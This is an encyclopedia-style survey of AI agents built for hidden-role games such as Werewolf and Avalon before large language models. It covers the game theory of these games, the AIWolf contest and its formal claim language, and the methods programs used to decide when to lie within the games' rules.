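# AI agents for hidden-role games before large language models

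## Hidden-role games and what they ask of a machine

In a hidden-role game, each player secretly receives a role that places them on one of two teams. The smaller team, called the informed minority, usually knows who is on which side. Members of the larger team know only their own roles, and they lose if they misjudge the others for too long. The best-known games of this kind are Werewolf, also known as Mafia, and The Resistance, with its offshoot Avalon.

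Between about 2013 and 2022, researchers wrote programs for hidden-role games that could not use natural language. The programs voted and played cards, and any messages they exchanged came from a fixed list. In *AI Wolf Contest*, Toriumi, Osawa and colleagues (2017) proposed Werewolf as a standard problem for artificial intelligence, comparable to chess, Go and poker, and built a platform where such programs could compete.

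### Werewolf

Dimitry Davidoff, then a psychology student in Moscow, devised the game in 1986. Play alternates between day and night. By day the surviving players talk and then vote, and whoever collects the most votes leaves the game. By night the werewolves secretly choose a victim, who leaves as well. The village wins once no werewolf remains. The werewolves win once they are as numerous as everyone else, although some rule sets let play run on until one side has gone entirely. Most versions add special roles:

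| Role | Team | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | Village | None |
| Seer (in Mafia, the detective) | Village | Learns each night whether one chosen player is a werewolf |
| Medium | Village | Learns whether the player who lost the day's vote was a werewolf |
| Bodyguard | Village | Protects one player each night from attack |
| Possessed | Werewolves | None; a human who wins if the werewolves win |
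| Werewolf | Werewolves | Attacks one player each night |

The possessed is a player who tries to help the werewolves but appears human to a seer who checks them. Under the contest rules in *A Novel Weighted Ensemble Learning Based Agent for the Werewolf Game* (2022), only the werewolves know who the werewolves are, so the possessed does not know whom to help.

A five-player version of Werewolf has two villagers, a seer, a possessed and one werewolf. *Development of Real-World Agent System for Werewolf Game* (Wang, Osawa and colleagues, 2018) had people play this version against robots. The medium and the bodyguard appear only in larger villages. In the five-player contest game, the seer acts on the night before the first day and so starts with one fact about one player. With so few players, the first day tends to settle the outcome, as *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly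 Trust LLMs* (2024) observes.

What the seer learns is of little use until the other players hear it, so seers are usually advised to announce their role and result together. Players call such an announcement a claim, or "coming out", which Japanese players write "CO". Any player can make one, even falsely. In a sample dialogue from *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game Through Situation Analysis and Persuasion Strategies* (2024), two players claim to be the seer on the same morning. One reports that player 5 is a werewolf, and the other reports that player 5 is human. The game has only one seer, so at least one of them is lying, and the liar is most likely the werewolf or the possessed.

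### The Resistance and Avalon

No player is eliminated during a game of The Resistance. With five players, three belong to the Resistance and two are spies who know each other. A leader proposes a team of two or three players for a mission, and all five vote openly on the proposal. If a majority rejects it, the next player proposes a team. The spies win the game if five proposals in a row are rejected. Once a team is approved, each member secretly plays a card marked success or fail. Resistance members must play success, while spies may play either. The mission fails if anyone plays a fail card. All players see how many fail cards were played, but not who played them. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, and the spies win after three failed ones.

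Avalon complicates this with more roles. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, a program that plays the version with three Resistance members and two spies. One Resistance member is Merlin, who knows who the spies are, and one spy is the Assassin. If the Resistance completes its three missions, the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and the spies win if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to steer the team away from the spies without appearing to know too much, so the majority also has something to hide.

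### How these games differ from chess and poker

Chess players see the whole position, while poker players can't see their opponents' cards. Still, every bet and fold in poker is public after the deal, and in the two-player game each player knows who the opponent is. In Avalon, players have to cooperate before they know who is on their side, and the mission cards add hidden actions throughout the game. Serrino and colleagues estimate that five-player Avalon has at least 10^56 distinct information sets, compared with about 10^14 for two-player limit poker.

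An information set consists of all the game situations that a player cannot tell apart, given what that player knows. In five-player Avalon, for example, there are 60 ways to deal out the roles. At the start, an ordinary Resistance member sees only one card, which leaves 24 possible deals. A spy is left with three, one for each player who might be Merlin. Merlin is left with two, because Merlin does not know which of the spies is the Assassin.

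A belief is a probability distribution over the possible role assignments. The ordinary Resistance member begins with equal weight on all 24. If two other players go on a mission and it fails, the player can rule out the four assignments that put both of them on the Resistance. To weigh the remaining 20 against one another, the player needs some idea of how a spy, a Merlin or an ordinary member tends to propose and vote. A deceiver tries to influence this weighing, because the rules don't settle it.

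Players in hidden-role games also talk. Economists call talk "cheap" when it doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff and nothing enforces its truth. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a small game to show that cheap talk can still be useful. Three players receive cards, two good and one bad. After a discussion they elect one of themselves, and the winner's team wins. If the two good cards are identical, the bad player can say whatever a good player would say, so the discussion reveals nothing and the good team wins at most two times in three. Suppose instead that the two good cards carry different marks and everyone announces a mark. The bad player has to repeat one of the two marks or give himself away, so whoever announces a mark that nobody else has announced is certainly good, and the good team wins every time. The bad player is free to lie in both versions,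 but in the second his lie contradicts something that another player knows.

### Equilibrium and self-play

Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. Such a strategy is less safe in hidden-role games because they can have several equilibria, and a player who follows one may have teammates who follow another.

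Carminati and colleagues add that the definition overlooks teamwork. It requires only that no single player could do better by changing alone, so a poor joint plan can qualify even though the whole team would gain by changing together. In their replacement, the majority picks the best joint plan on the assumption that the minority knows the plan and responds as well as possible. This assumption is needed because a hidden-role game only works if the minority can imitate the majority. If the minority had to fix its behaviour first, the majority could adopt a password that the minority did not know, ask for it in the first round and expose every impostor.

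Programs often search for good strategies through self-play, in which an agent trains only against copies of itself. This method needs no records of human games, but in hidden-role games the agent learns to read the habits of its copies, and unfamiliar players may have different habits.

### Concealment, bluff and lie

The word "deception" covers several kinds of behaviour in these games, and a program may be capable of one without the others.

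Concealment means choosing actions that a player with a different role would also choose, so that others learn little about the player's own role. For example, a werewolf might vote exactly as a villager would, or Merlin might approve a doubtful team because an ordinary good player would have approved it.

A bluff is an action, as distinct from a statement, that makes a false belief about the player's role more likely. For example, a spy might vote against a team that includes the other spy and so look loyal. Whether an action is a bluff or only concealment depends on what observers expect. If a spy plays a success card on the first mission and everyone expects spies to do that, observers learn almost nothing from the card, and the play is only concealment. If they expect spies to sabotage at every chance, the same play is a bluff because it makes them more likely to think the spy is loyal.

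A lie is a false statement in a vocabulary the players share. The standard example is a werewolf claiming to be the seer. A program can lie in this sense if it has a set of messages with agreed meanings, even without free conversation, but not if it can only vote and play cards.

### What concealment alone can achieve

The simplest form of Werewolf shows how much the minority gets from concealment. Take one werewolf and four villagers without special roles, start with a day vote, and let every vote fall at random. The villagers catch the werewolf at once with probability 1/5. Otherwise a villager leaves, the werewolf kills another at night, and three players remain, so the second vote succeeds with probability 1/3. If that fails too, the werewolf is alone with one villager and has won. The villagers' chance is

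1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15, or about 47%.

*A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) gives the general formula for a single werewolf among n players. The werewolf wins with probability (n−1)!!/n!!, where the double exclamation mark means multiplying every second number, counting down; for five players this is (4 × 2)/(5 × 3 × 1) = 8/15. Oddly, adding a villager to a four-player game raises the werewolf's chance of winning from 37.5% to 53% under Migdał's rules, which settle a tied vote by chance. The village gets two rounds of voting either way, but with five players it has to pick the werewolf out of a larger group each time.

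In this bare game, neither side can improve on random voting. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved this in *Mafia* for any number of werewolves. The villagers can force a random vote as long as they are in the majority. All players announce a number at the same moment, and the villagers vote for the player given by the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of players. The werewolves cannot steer the result if even one player picks a number at random. No other scheme helps the villagers more, because the werewolves can follow it as though they were villagers, and it then eliminates every player with equal probability. A werewolf who conceals perfectly therefore holds the five-player village to a 47% chance of winning. If a village wins more often than that over many games, it is using something the werewolf revealed.

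The five-player contest game has the same baseline if everyone votes at random, because the seer's knowledge then goes unused and the possessed counts as a human.

### How large a minority makes a fair game

Braverman and colleagues then asked how many werewolves, or mafiosi in their terms, it takes to balance a large game. Without a detective, the answer is on the order of √R, where R is the total number of players. Their first theorem states that if there are about η√R mafiosi, for some fixed number η, and R is large enough, the mafia's chance of winning lies between two bounds that depend only on η and are strictly between 0 and 1. The lower bound approaches 1 as η grows, and the upper bound approaches 0 as η shrinks. In their simulations, the two sides had equal chances with about 0.643√R mafiosi, or about 64 among 10,000 players.

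The proof for small minorities uses the quantity M(M−1)/R, which stays the same on average from one round to the next. If M starts near √R, this quantity starts near 1. It then changes almost predictably until the last rounds, when few players are left and chance dominates.

In *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, Yao (2008) objected that the theorem fails as stated, because even a lone mafioso has some chance of winning any finite game. The objection assumes that R stays fixed while η shrinks. The wording allows "large enough" to depend on η, and the theorem holds if it does. Yao's own bounds support the square-root rule either way.

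Adding a single detective makes the mafia size needed for a balanced game proportional to R, the number of players. The second theorem of Braverman and colleagues shows that if the mafia makes up a fixed fraction of the players, below 1/49, then for large R each side's chance of winning stays above some positive constant. The mafia's chance goes to zero as that fraction does, so a mafia of √R, which gave a balanced game without a detective, almost surely loses. With enough detectives, a mafia that makes up any fixed fraction below one half also almost surely loses.

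In the strategy behind the proof, the detective's most valuable discoveries are innocent people rather than mafiosi. The detective investigates players at random for a while, sends an encrypted list of confirmed citizens to everyone on it, and then asks all the players to vote him or her out. The elimination reveals the detective's role, which shows that the list can be trusted. The citizens on the list then use an anonymous ballot to direct every later vote at someone who is not on it. A mafioso gains nothing by posing as the detective, because the citizens vote out everyone who claims the role, in the order in which they claimed it.

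That strategy gives bounds on the odds but is not necessarily optimal. In *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, Brand (2026) found the first provably optimal play for a game with a detective, restricted to one detective and one mafioso. Brand conjectures that the mafioso's chance of winning falls roughly as 1/n for an odd number of players n; without a detective, it falls only as 1/√n. The optimal mafioso still conceals their role, behaving as a villager by day and killing at random by night. With five or more players, a mafioso who falsely claims to be the detective is certain to lose, because the claim leaves two suspects and everyone else is then known to be honest.

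This reasoning fails when the minority has two members, since one can claim to be the detective while the other hides among the villagers. In five-player Werewolf, the werewolf's side consists of the werewolf and the possessed. The possessed can pose as the seer while the werewolf keeps quiet, so the lie that ruins a lone mafioso may help their side.

The players in these proofs also have encryption, anonymous ballots and unlimited messages. The early programs had only votes, cards and, in some games, a short list of permitted statements. They could not plead, joke or explain away an awkward vote, so any deception had to be carried out through those few moves.

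## The AIWolf contest and its formal language for claims

In 2013 a group of Japanese AI researchers started AIWolf, a project to build a program that could play Werewolf in place of a person. They first set up a public server where programs could play one another, along with a small formal language in which the programs could make true or false claims.

### Why the founders chose Werewolf

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and in 2013 another beat a professional player of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Researchers had studied the mathematics of Werewolf and the records of human games, but Toriumi, Kajiwara and colleagues noted in *Development of AI Wolf Server* (2014) that nobody had yet built an agent that played it. Such an agent would have to persuade and deceive. It would also need to keep track of what another player takes it to be, and whether that player realises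 that the agent knows this.

Shinoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2014) proposed Werewolf as a measure of progress in AI in *"Are you a Werewolf?" becomes a Standard Problem for General Artificial Intelligence*. That case still had to hold after researchers solved two-player limit poker in 2015 and a program beat a top human at Go in 2016. *AI Wolf Contest* defends it on the grounds that a Werewolf player, unsure who the opponents are, has to consider several explanations of what everyone else is doing. The paper also doubts that a stable strategy exists, since the werewolves will copy any behaviour that marks a player as loyal.

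The founders modelled the project on RoboCup, the robot football contest. Entrants would compete each year, and the organisers would publish the finalists' code for the next year's entrants to build on.

The aims went beyond winning. In *Development of Game AI by using Collective Intelligence*, Toriumi, Inaba and colleagues (2016) wanted to find out how people can enjoy playing with AI. The server paper had already suggested that an agent playing against humans should sometimes let itself be fooled, to keep the game interesting.

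### When the first contest took place

The first full AIWolf contest took place on 27 August 2015 at CEDEC, a Japanese conference for game developers. *AI Wolf Contest* calls it the "first", although the organisers count their annual contests from 2014. In 2014 they were still planning a tutorial for November and a contest for about March 2015.

The numbering of later contests fits too. In *Japanese chatbots impersonate werewolves*, Fong (2017) called the 2017 CEDEC event the third. In *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*, Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020) counted four national contests before the first international one in 2019. The year 2014 probably refers to the "mini games" that the group had run since then at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, according to Fong.

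### The server

The server acts as the game master. It sends an agent a request, such as to talk, vote or, for the seer, inspect a player, and the agent returns its answer. Each request includes the information that agent is allowed to see: the day, the surviving players, the previous day's votes and the messages so far. Only werewolves receive the names of the other werewolves and the messages on their private "whisper" channel, and only the seer receives the results of its inspections.

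Agents can connect to the server over a network or run on the same machine. Running them on the same machine is much faster and makes very long contests practical. The organisers supplied default behaviour for every role, so an entrant could begin by programming just one. A finished agent had to be able to play every role, because the server reshuffled the roles between games.

The same agents played together for a set of 100 games. The rules AIWolf (2023) published for a later contest let an agent keep its memory throughout a set, so it can learn how the others behave when they are werewolves. This means a lie that works early in a set may fail later.

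### Ten permitted messages

The organisers judged that natural language posed too many problems for a first contest. Their 2014 server accepted only three kinds of statement: an agent could claim a role, report something it knew, or name a player it suspected. By the 2015 contest the language had ten messages:

| Message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| estimate(agent, role) | I think this agent has this role |
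| comingout(agent, role) | I declare that this agent has this role |
| divined(agent, species) | As seer, I found this agent to be a human or a werewolf |
| inquested(agent, species) | As medium, I found the player we voted out to be a human or a werewolf |
| guarded(agent) | As bodyguard, I protected this agent |
| vote(agent) | I will vote for this agent |
| agree(day, id) | I agree with that numbered statement |
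| disagree(day, id) | I disagree with that numbered statement |
| skip() | I have nothing to say this turn, but I want to keep listening |
| over() | I am ready to end today's discussion |

The messages come from Werewolf BBS, a Japanese bulletin board where people play the game in writing. The site allows villagers 20 messages a day and werewolves 30, so players rely on abbreviations such as "CO". Researchers had already analysed these logs. For example, *You Will Be Executed If You Keep Chatting* labelled utterances by content to see how a player's style of talk affected whom others chose to attack or vote out.

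The AIWolf organisers checked their ten messages against the logs and found that the messages could express about half of the utterances people wrote. This figure doesn't measure how much the other half affected who won.

The server requires messages to have the right form but not to be true, so agents can lie. The 2023 rules suggest that werewolves use the whisper channel before the first day's talk to plan their false claims. The possessed has no access to that channel, so it has to lie without consulting anyone.

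### A false seer claim, step by step

The seer's results can expose the werewolves, so the werewolves have to kill the seer or make the village doubt those results. Toriumi and colleagues explain in the server paper that this is why someone on the werewolves' side so often claims to be the seer. A werewolf who does this knows who the other werewolves are and can report correct results, which makes the lie hard to detect. The possessed doesn't know who the werewolves are and has to guess. If a wrong guess leads the village to vote out the possessed, the werewolves still gain because one fewer human remains.

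In an example village of five, agent 1 is the seer, agents 2 and 3 are villagers, agent 4 is the werewolf and agent 5 is the possessed. During the night, agent 1 inspects agent 2 and learns that it is human. In the morning, agent 5 speaks first and sends `comingout(Agent 5, Seer)`. Agent 1 responds with `comingout(Agent 1, Seer)`. On the next turn, agent 5 sends `divined(Agent 3, Werewolf)`, which it made up, and agent 1 sends `divined(Agent 2, Human)`, which is true.

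Suppose everyone assumes that the real seer will speak up and that villagers never pose as one, although human villagers sometimes do. One of the two claimants must then be the seer, and the other must be the werewolf or the possessed. There are 60 ways to deal out the roles, and only six of them fit these messages. Each player can narrow the list further with what they privately know:

| Player | Possible deals before the messages | Possible deals after | What the player now knows |
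|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, seer | 9 | 5 | Agent 5 is the werewolf or the possessed |
| Agent 2, villager | 24 | 5 | One of the claimants is lying, but not which |
| Agent 3, villager | 24 | 3 | Agent 5 is lying, so agent 1 is the seer |
| Agent 4, werewolf | 12 | 1 | Everyone's role |
| Agent 5, possessed | 12 | 2 | Agent 1 is the seer, and the werewolf is agent 3 or agent 4 |

The werewolf, agent 4, learns the most. It knows that agent 3 is human, so agent 5's report must be false, and agent 5 must be the possessed, the only other player on the werewolf's side. By lying in public, agent 5 has shown the werewolf whom to trust and whom to attack that night. Agent 5 also risked accusing its own ally, with a one-in-three chance of doing so, because the werewolf could have been any of agents 2, 3 and 4.

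The lie is most likely to mislead agent 2. Five deals remain possible for agent 2, and the werewolf is agent 5 in two of them, agent 3 in two and agent 4 in one. If agent 2 weights them equally, the probability that agent 4 is the werewolf has fallen from 1/4 to 1/5. A better player would also consider how likely each deal was to produce these messages.

Now suppose the village votes out agent 5. The game continues, so agent 5 was not the werewolf. During the night agent 4 kills agent 1, which leaves agents 2, 3 and 4. Agent 3 can work out that agent 4 is the werewolf. For agent 2, three deals are still possible, and agent 3 is the werewolf in two of them. If agent 2 relies on that count, it votes with agent 4 against agent 3, and the werewolf wins.

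Agent 3 can do little about this with ten messages. It can send `estimate(Agent 4, Werewolf)`, but agent 4 can send the same message about agent 3. Neither can give a reason or say how sure it is, and agent 2 cannot question them. In a face-to-face game, somebody would probably have asked agent 5 on the first day why it inspected agent 3, and agent 5 would have had to make up a reason as well as the result.

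### The results of 2015

Seventy-eight teams registered for the 2015 contest, and 45 submitted a program. The organisers rejected seven programs because of errors, and the other 38 played a preliminary round in villages of 15. The best 15 went on to a final of 1,124,890 games. In each game, every agent on the winning side scored one point.

Win rates in the preliminary round ranged from 0.3629 to 0.4915. The agents ranked 15th and 16th did not differ significantly, so luck decided which of them got the last spot in the final. In the final, the top five agents were significantly stronger than the other ten, and the winner, UDON, was significantly stronger than all the rest. Over more than a million games, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.05 percentage points, so even a very small lead could be statistically significant.

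Even the best agent in the preliminary round won less than half of its games, so the average win rate was below half too. The 2023 rules describe a village of 15, with 11 players on the village's side and 4 on the werewolves' side. With that mix, the average falls below half only if the werewolves' side wins more often than the village, because fewer agents share in a werewolf victory. If the 2015 villages had the same mix, the werewolves' side must have won most of the preliminary games.

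The best and worst agents are 13 points apart, which seems small for programs of such different quality. One reason is that an agent wins or loses with its whole team. A village agent has ten teammates drawn from the contest entrants and casts one of 15 votes on the first day. The University of Tsukuba's *AIWolf Project* page describes the extreme case, in which the other players act mostly at random and a skilled player cannot win more often than chance.

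The other reason is that roles rotate. An agent is the seer in only one game out of 15. If its skill as seer raised the village's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, and it was average in every other role, its overall win rate would go up by one point.

Results for separate roles are therefore more informative. The finalists did better than the eliminated agents in every role, with the widest gaps, 4 to 5 percentage points, for the seer and the werewolf. In the preliminary round, win rates were similar for the villager, medium and bodyguard but different for the seer, werewolf and possessed. *AI Wolf Contest* takes this to mean that the last three roles require special skills. Results for the possessed were the most unusual, as some high-ranking finalists did worse in that role than low-ranking ones.

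The seer has to make the village believe a true claim, and the werewolf and the possessed often have to make it believe a false one. A higher win rate does not show that a program was better at this, because a werewolf can also win by voting sensibly or by killing the right people at night. After the contest, the press took up the idea of "lying AIs".

### Requests and reasons

Later versions of the language filled some of the gaps. Hirotaka Osawa, one of the founders, and three co-authors presented an extended design at a workshop on automated negotiation in 2019. As Aydoğan and colleagues describe the version in use that year, an agent could ask another for information or for an action, and it could combine statements with logical operators. It could also give a reason. To announce a vote for agent 3 on the grounds that agent 3 had not voted for agent 4, a werewolf, it would send:

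`BECAUSE (AND (NOT agent3 VOTE agent4) (COMINGOUT agent4 werewolf)) (VOTE agent3)`

By 2023 the language had 23 kinds of message.

A reason like this one is useful because everyone can check part of it by looking up how agent 3 voted. The new forms would have helped agent 3 less in the five-player example, because its argument there starts from the premise that it is a villager, and agent 4 can assert the same about itself.

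Contestants hardly used the additions. The 2019 contest drew 94 registrations and 74 programs, of which 43 were disqualified for bugs. All 15 finalists came from Japanese institutions. Aydoğan and colleagues found that none of the winning agents relied much on logic or reasons. The agents watched what the others sent, estimated their roles and exchanged very little, a style that the organisers called "wait and detect" and regarded as a dead end. Most finalists had adapted programs that won the previous year, before these features existed. An agent also had little to gain from giving a reason if the other agents had no code to weigh it.

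The 2019 winner, Takeda, won 60% of its games overall and 68% of those it played as a villager. One villager among 15 players has too little influence to reach 68% alone, so the village side probably won most games in that final. It had apparently lost most games in the 2015 preliminary round. The two fields of entrants were very different, but this change would be expected if the programs had improved faster at detecting lies than at telling them.

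## How AIWolf agents decided when to lie

The AIWolf protocol let agents lie, but their programmers had to decide when they would. A false claim involves choosing whether to claim a role, which role to claim and on which turn, and then which player to report on and what result to give. Some programmers wrote rules for these choices, and some copied them from human games. Others trained agents by trial and error or gave them a model of what the other players believed.

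### Rules written by hand

A rule-based agent chooses its action based on its role, the day and the claims so far. *Research into a Werewolf Game AI Based on Strategies* (Ito and Grimbergen, 2017) presents a simulator for 15-player villages that runs on such rules. The possessed always claims to be the seer, and the werewolves never claim anything. The seer inspects a random player who has made no claim, the werewolves attack one, and the bodyguard protects the seer. The village votes at random among players who have made no claim. If the real seer is still unknown late in the game, the village votes first for players whom a claimed seer has called a werewolf.

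These rules don't estimate whether anyone will believe the possessed. The role alone determines the lie, so its success depends on the accuracy of the programmer's assumptions about the other players. According to Ito and Grimbergen, contest programmers also relied on such assumptions, building their agents on the premise that only the werewolves' side lies.

### Frequencies copied from human games

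In *Simulation of the Werewolf Game using Action Probability based on Play Log*, Hirata, Inaba and colleagues (2015) wanted an agent that would lie when people would. They took 3,726 games from Werewolf BBS, the bulletin board that the organisers had used as a model for the contest's messages. Its logs record votes and the use of special powers, but claims appear only as ordinary Japanese sentences, so they wrote 477 text patterns to identify both claims and reported results.

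A text pattern meant to find seer claims can also match a joke, or a question such as "What would you do if I said I was the seer?" The researchers therefore accepted a seer claim only if the player went on to report a result every day until death or the end of the game. In earlier tests, this method found claims with 98.4% precision. The researchers had no such filter for the reported results. In ten games containing 156 reports, the patterns found 137 and read 114 of those correctly.

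The agent makes eight decisions, including whether a werewolf makes a false claim and whom a werewolf posing as the seer pretends to inspect. For each one, the program describes the situation s by counts, such as the number of players who have claimed to be the seer and the number whom a seer has called human. It then chooses action a with the frequency that people chose it in the same situation:

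p(a|s) = n(s,a) / Σ n(s,a′)

Here n(s,a) is the number of times a player in the logs took action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions. In one example, a real seer and a werewolf have both claimed to be the seer, and neither has reported a result. The werewolves in the logs chose one kind of victim 432 times and another 114 times, so the agent chooses them with probabilities of 79.1% and 20.9%. The paper's table gives the larger figure for players who had made no claim, but its text gives it for those who had claimed to be the seer.

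Hirata and colleagues ran 10,000 games with 15 agents, three of them werewolves, and another 10,000 with agents that acted at random.

| Players | Village wins | Werewolves win |
|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| Agents copying human frequencies | 42.3% | 57.7% |
| People on Werewolf BBS | 61.9% | 38.1% |

The abstract gives the werewolves 56%, but the count of 5,765 wins supports the 57.7% in the table.

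Copying human players closed about half the gap between random play and human play. Hirata and colleagues attributed the rest to misread reports, situations defined without the number of days left, and missing roles. Their simulation had no possessed and no freemasons, villagers who know each other to be human. The lack of freemasons may explain part of the village's shortfall, but the lack of a possessed cannot, because that role would have helped the werewolves.

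The method also records how often people lied in a situation without separating the lies that worked from those that failed. Better text patterns would not fix this. A werewolf agent built this way lies as often as the average player did.

### Learning from wins and losses

Reinforcement learning uses the results of games directly. In its common form, Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of how well things will go if it takes action a in situation s. After each move it shifts that estimate towards

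r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A deep Q-network replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which can also produce values for situations it has never met.

Kajiwara, Toriumi and Inaba applied reinforcement learning to Werewolf in *Design of Agent in "Are you a Werewolf?" using Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Tianhe Wang and Tomoyuki Kaneko followed with *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Werewolf Game Agents*, which the Chessprogramming Wiki lists as a 2018 conference paper.

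Agents that learned to play did not always learn when to lie. *Application of Deep Q Network in Werewolf Game Agents* divides an agent's task into two problems: choosing targets for votes and special powers, and exchanging information with other players. Its network chooses only the targets. Such an agent can learn whom to attack, but another part of the program, such as a hand-written rule, has to produce its claims.

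Fukuda and Anada (2020), in *An Agent for Werewolf Game using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied learning to the agent's conversation. One of their networks estimates every player's role from everything said in a 15-player game. A deep Q-network then chooses the general direction of the agent's reply based on what other players have said to it.

*Werewolf Game Agent Using Q-learning and Estimation of Role* reports that contest agents won too rarely as werewolves, the role that most needs to deceive. It describes an agent that always plays the werewolf and combines Q-learning with estimates of the other players' roles. The agent played against past contest entrants in villages of 11 and 15 players, and its win rates supported the method.

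It is hard to learn from wins and losses which false claims help, because the other players speak, vote and die between a claim and the result, and the final reward does not show which move mattered. Suppose that a better lie raises a werewolf's win rate from 50% to 51%. Even after 10,000 games with the old lie and 10,000 with the new one, the expected difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, too little to rule out luck. A lie learned this way may also fail against other opponents.

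### Modelling what the others believe

Misleading someone is easier if you know what they already think, so Nakamura, Inaba and colleagues (2016) gave their AIWolf agent two kinds of model. The "self model" represents the other players' roles from the agent's point of view, and the "others model" represents the roles from each of the other players' points of view. For example, an agent playing the werewolf knows that player 3 is human, but its others model can show that player 2 suspects player 3. That makes player 3 a promising target for a false report.

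Nakamura and colleagues reported that combining perspectives raised the agent's win rate. However, *Keeping the Story Straight* (Eger and Martens, 2018) points out that the method relies on experts to supply the baseline for its role probabilities.

*A Novel Weighted Ensemble Learning Based Agent for the Werewolf Game* addresses the narrower problem of predicting which players will vote against the agent that day. For each player, the agent counts the friendly and hostile messages about itself and adds up the length of the hostile ones. It passes these numbers to five random forests, collections of decision trees that vote on an answer. Each forest had trained on 500 games against a different program. The forests' combined prediction was right about 80% of the time against a contest program they had not trained on.

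The agent predicted which player would vote against it and tried to vote that player out. It won 45.3% of its five-player games, while Takeda, the 2019 contest winner, won 65.3%. The agent could recognise a hostile player but had only a very basic strategy for responding, and it could not work out which message might change that player's mind.

### How many levels of belief a liar needs

Two projects outside the contest went further and had agents choose their lies by predicting how they would affect other players' beliefs. The earlier one came from a game for children aged 9 to 11 about conflict between cultures. *Lie to Me* (Dias, Reis and Paiva, 2013) compared werewolves with one and two levels of "theory of mind", the ability to represent what others think. A werewolf with one level represents what a villager believes, and one with two levels also represents what the villager thinks the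 werewolf believes.

In this version of Werewolf, four villagers and a werewolf take turns to accuse someone, and one player leaves after each round. The werewolf wins if it is still there when only one villager remains. It knows that everyone else is innocent, so each of its accusations is a lie. Dias, Aylett and colleagues (2013), in *The Great Deceivers*, list the rules by which the villagers react to accusations:

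- They suspect anyone whom an unsuspected player accuses.
- They stop suspecting a player who accuses someone they already suspect.
- They suspect those who accused a villager who then left the game.
- They assume that an accuser suspects the person accused, and that the person accused suspects the accuser in return.

Both werewolves know these rules and can use them to work out whom each villager suspects. The one-level werewolf tries to remove players who suspect it and to direct suspicion at someone nobody has accused yet. This draws attention, because a new accusation gives its target a reason to suspect the werewolf. The two-level werewolf tries to make a villager think that they both suspect the same person. It joins accusations others have already made, which can clear it of suspicion under the second rule.

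The one-level werewolf lost all ten of its games. The two-level werewolf won two out of ten and lasted 0.6 rounds longer on average. If players left at random, a werewolf would survive to the end with probability 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 40%, and would lose all ten games less than 1% of the time. The one-level werewolf's accusations therefore probably revealed its role.

The case for the second level is weaker. If the two versions were equally good and together won two of their 20 games, the two-level version would still win both about 24% of the time.

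Dias and colleagues also showed 60 people a video of one version or the other. Those who saw the two-level werewolf rated it as more intelligent and better at deceiving. But each video showed that version's best game, and the one-level werewolf had never won, so viewers may have been rating the outcome as much as the lying.

### Choosing a lie by its expected effect

Eger and Martens built agents for One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which has one night, one discussion and one vote. The village wins if it votes out a werewolf. Some roles can exchange cards during the night, and the card players hold at the end determines their side. A player who started as a werewolf may therefore be on the village's side by morning without knowing it. The agents take turns making fixed statements about who has or had which card and what they did at night, instead of conversing freely.

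Each agent keeps a list of possible worlds, meaning all the arrangements of cards that fit what it has seen. It tracks the other players' lists too. When someone makes a statement, the agent does not delete the worlds in which the statement is false. It counts a lie against them, and a world that requires f lies receives the weight

1 / (1 + f).

Suppose a listener considers two worlds, one in which player B is a villager and one in which B is the werewolf. When B claims to be a villager, the worlds get weights of 1 and 1/2, so the listener's belief that B is a villager rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If B repeats the claim, the belief rises to 3/4, and after a third time to 4/5. These agents count each repetition as new evidence, which a careful listener would not do, since a werewolf can repeat a claim as easily as a villager can. Their opponents can exploit this error.

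The agent chooses what to say by searching for the sequence of statements that brings the other players' beliefs closest to its goal. A werewolf's usual goal is to make the others believe it is a villager, and its typical plan is to claim this three times in a row. If another player then claims to be the seer and to have seen its werewolf card, the werewolf may instead claim to be the seer, to make the accusation less believable.

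Eger and Martens tested the agents in five-player games, running 4,000 for each setting. All agents voted for the player they thought most likely to be a werewolf, so differences in the results came from what they said. When no cards could change hands, the werewolf's win rates were roughly as follows:

| Werewolf's statements | Village's statements | Werewolf wins |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Random | 90% |
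| Planned | Planned | 50% |
| Random | Planned | 15% |

This test gives the clearest evidence, among tests of these methods, that choosing lies by their expected effect can win games, but the conditions favoured it. Every agent updated its beliefs in the same way, so a werewolf's model of its listeners was accurate from the start. The werewolves of Dias and colleagues had the same advantage because they knew the villagers' rules.

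Eger and Martens were mainly interested in how long an agent should stick to a story. Their agent switches plans only if the new plan's score is more than α times the score the old plan had when the agent adopted it. With α = 0 it always takes the latest plan, and with an infinite α it never changes plans. When cards could change hands, the best α for the werewolf depended on its opponents. Setting α = 1 did better against agents that spoke at random but worse against agents that replanned every turn.

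In a game where all four opponents had special roles, the werewolf won only about 4% of the time, and it never won if those opponents held firmly to their plans. This was partly because the agent had to be 70% sure that it was still the werewolf before it acted as one, and it was slow to change its story when others' statements suggested otherwise. Lowering the threshold to 50% restored the 4% win rate. At a still lower threshold, some werewolves revealed their role because they were not certain enough of it to hide it.

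*A Study of AI Agent Commitment in One Night Ultimate Werewolf* (Eger and Martens, 2019), a follow-up with 71 human players, compared agents that never changed plan, agents that replanned every turn, and agents that compromised between the two. Players tended to believe either all or none of what the agents with fixed plans told them. The average ratings for the three kinds of agent did not differ significantly. Several players complained that the agents ignored their questions, a fault that games between programs would not have exposed.

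### Werewolves who never lie

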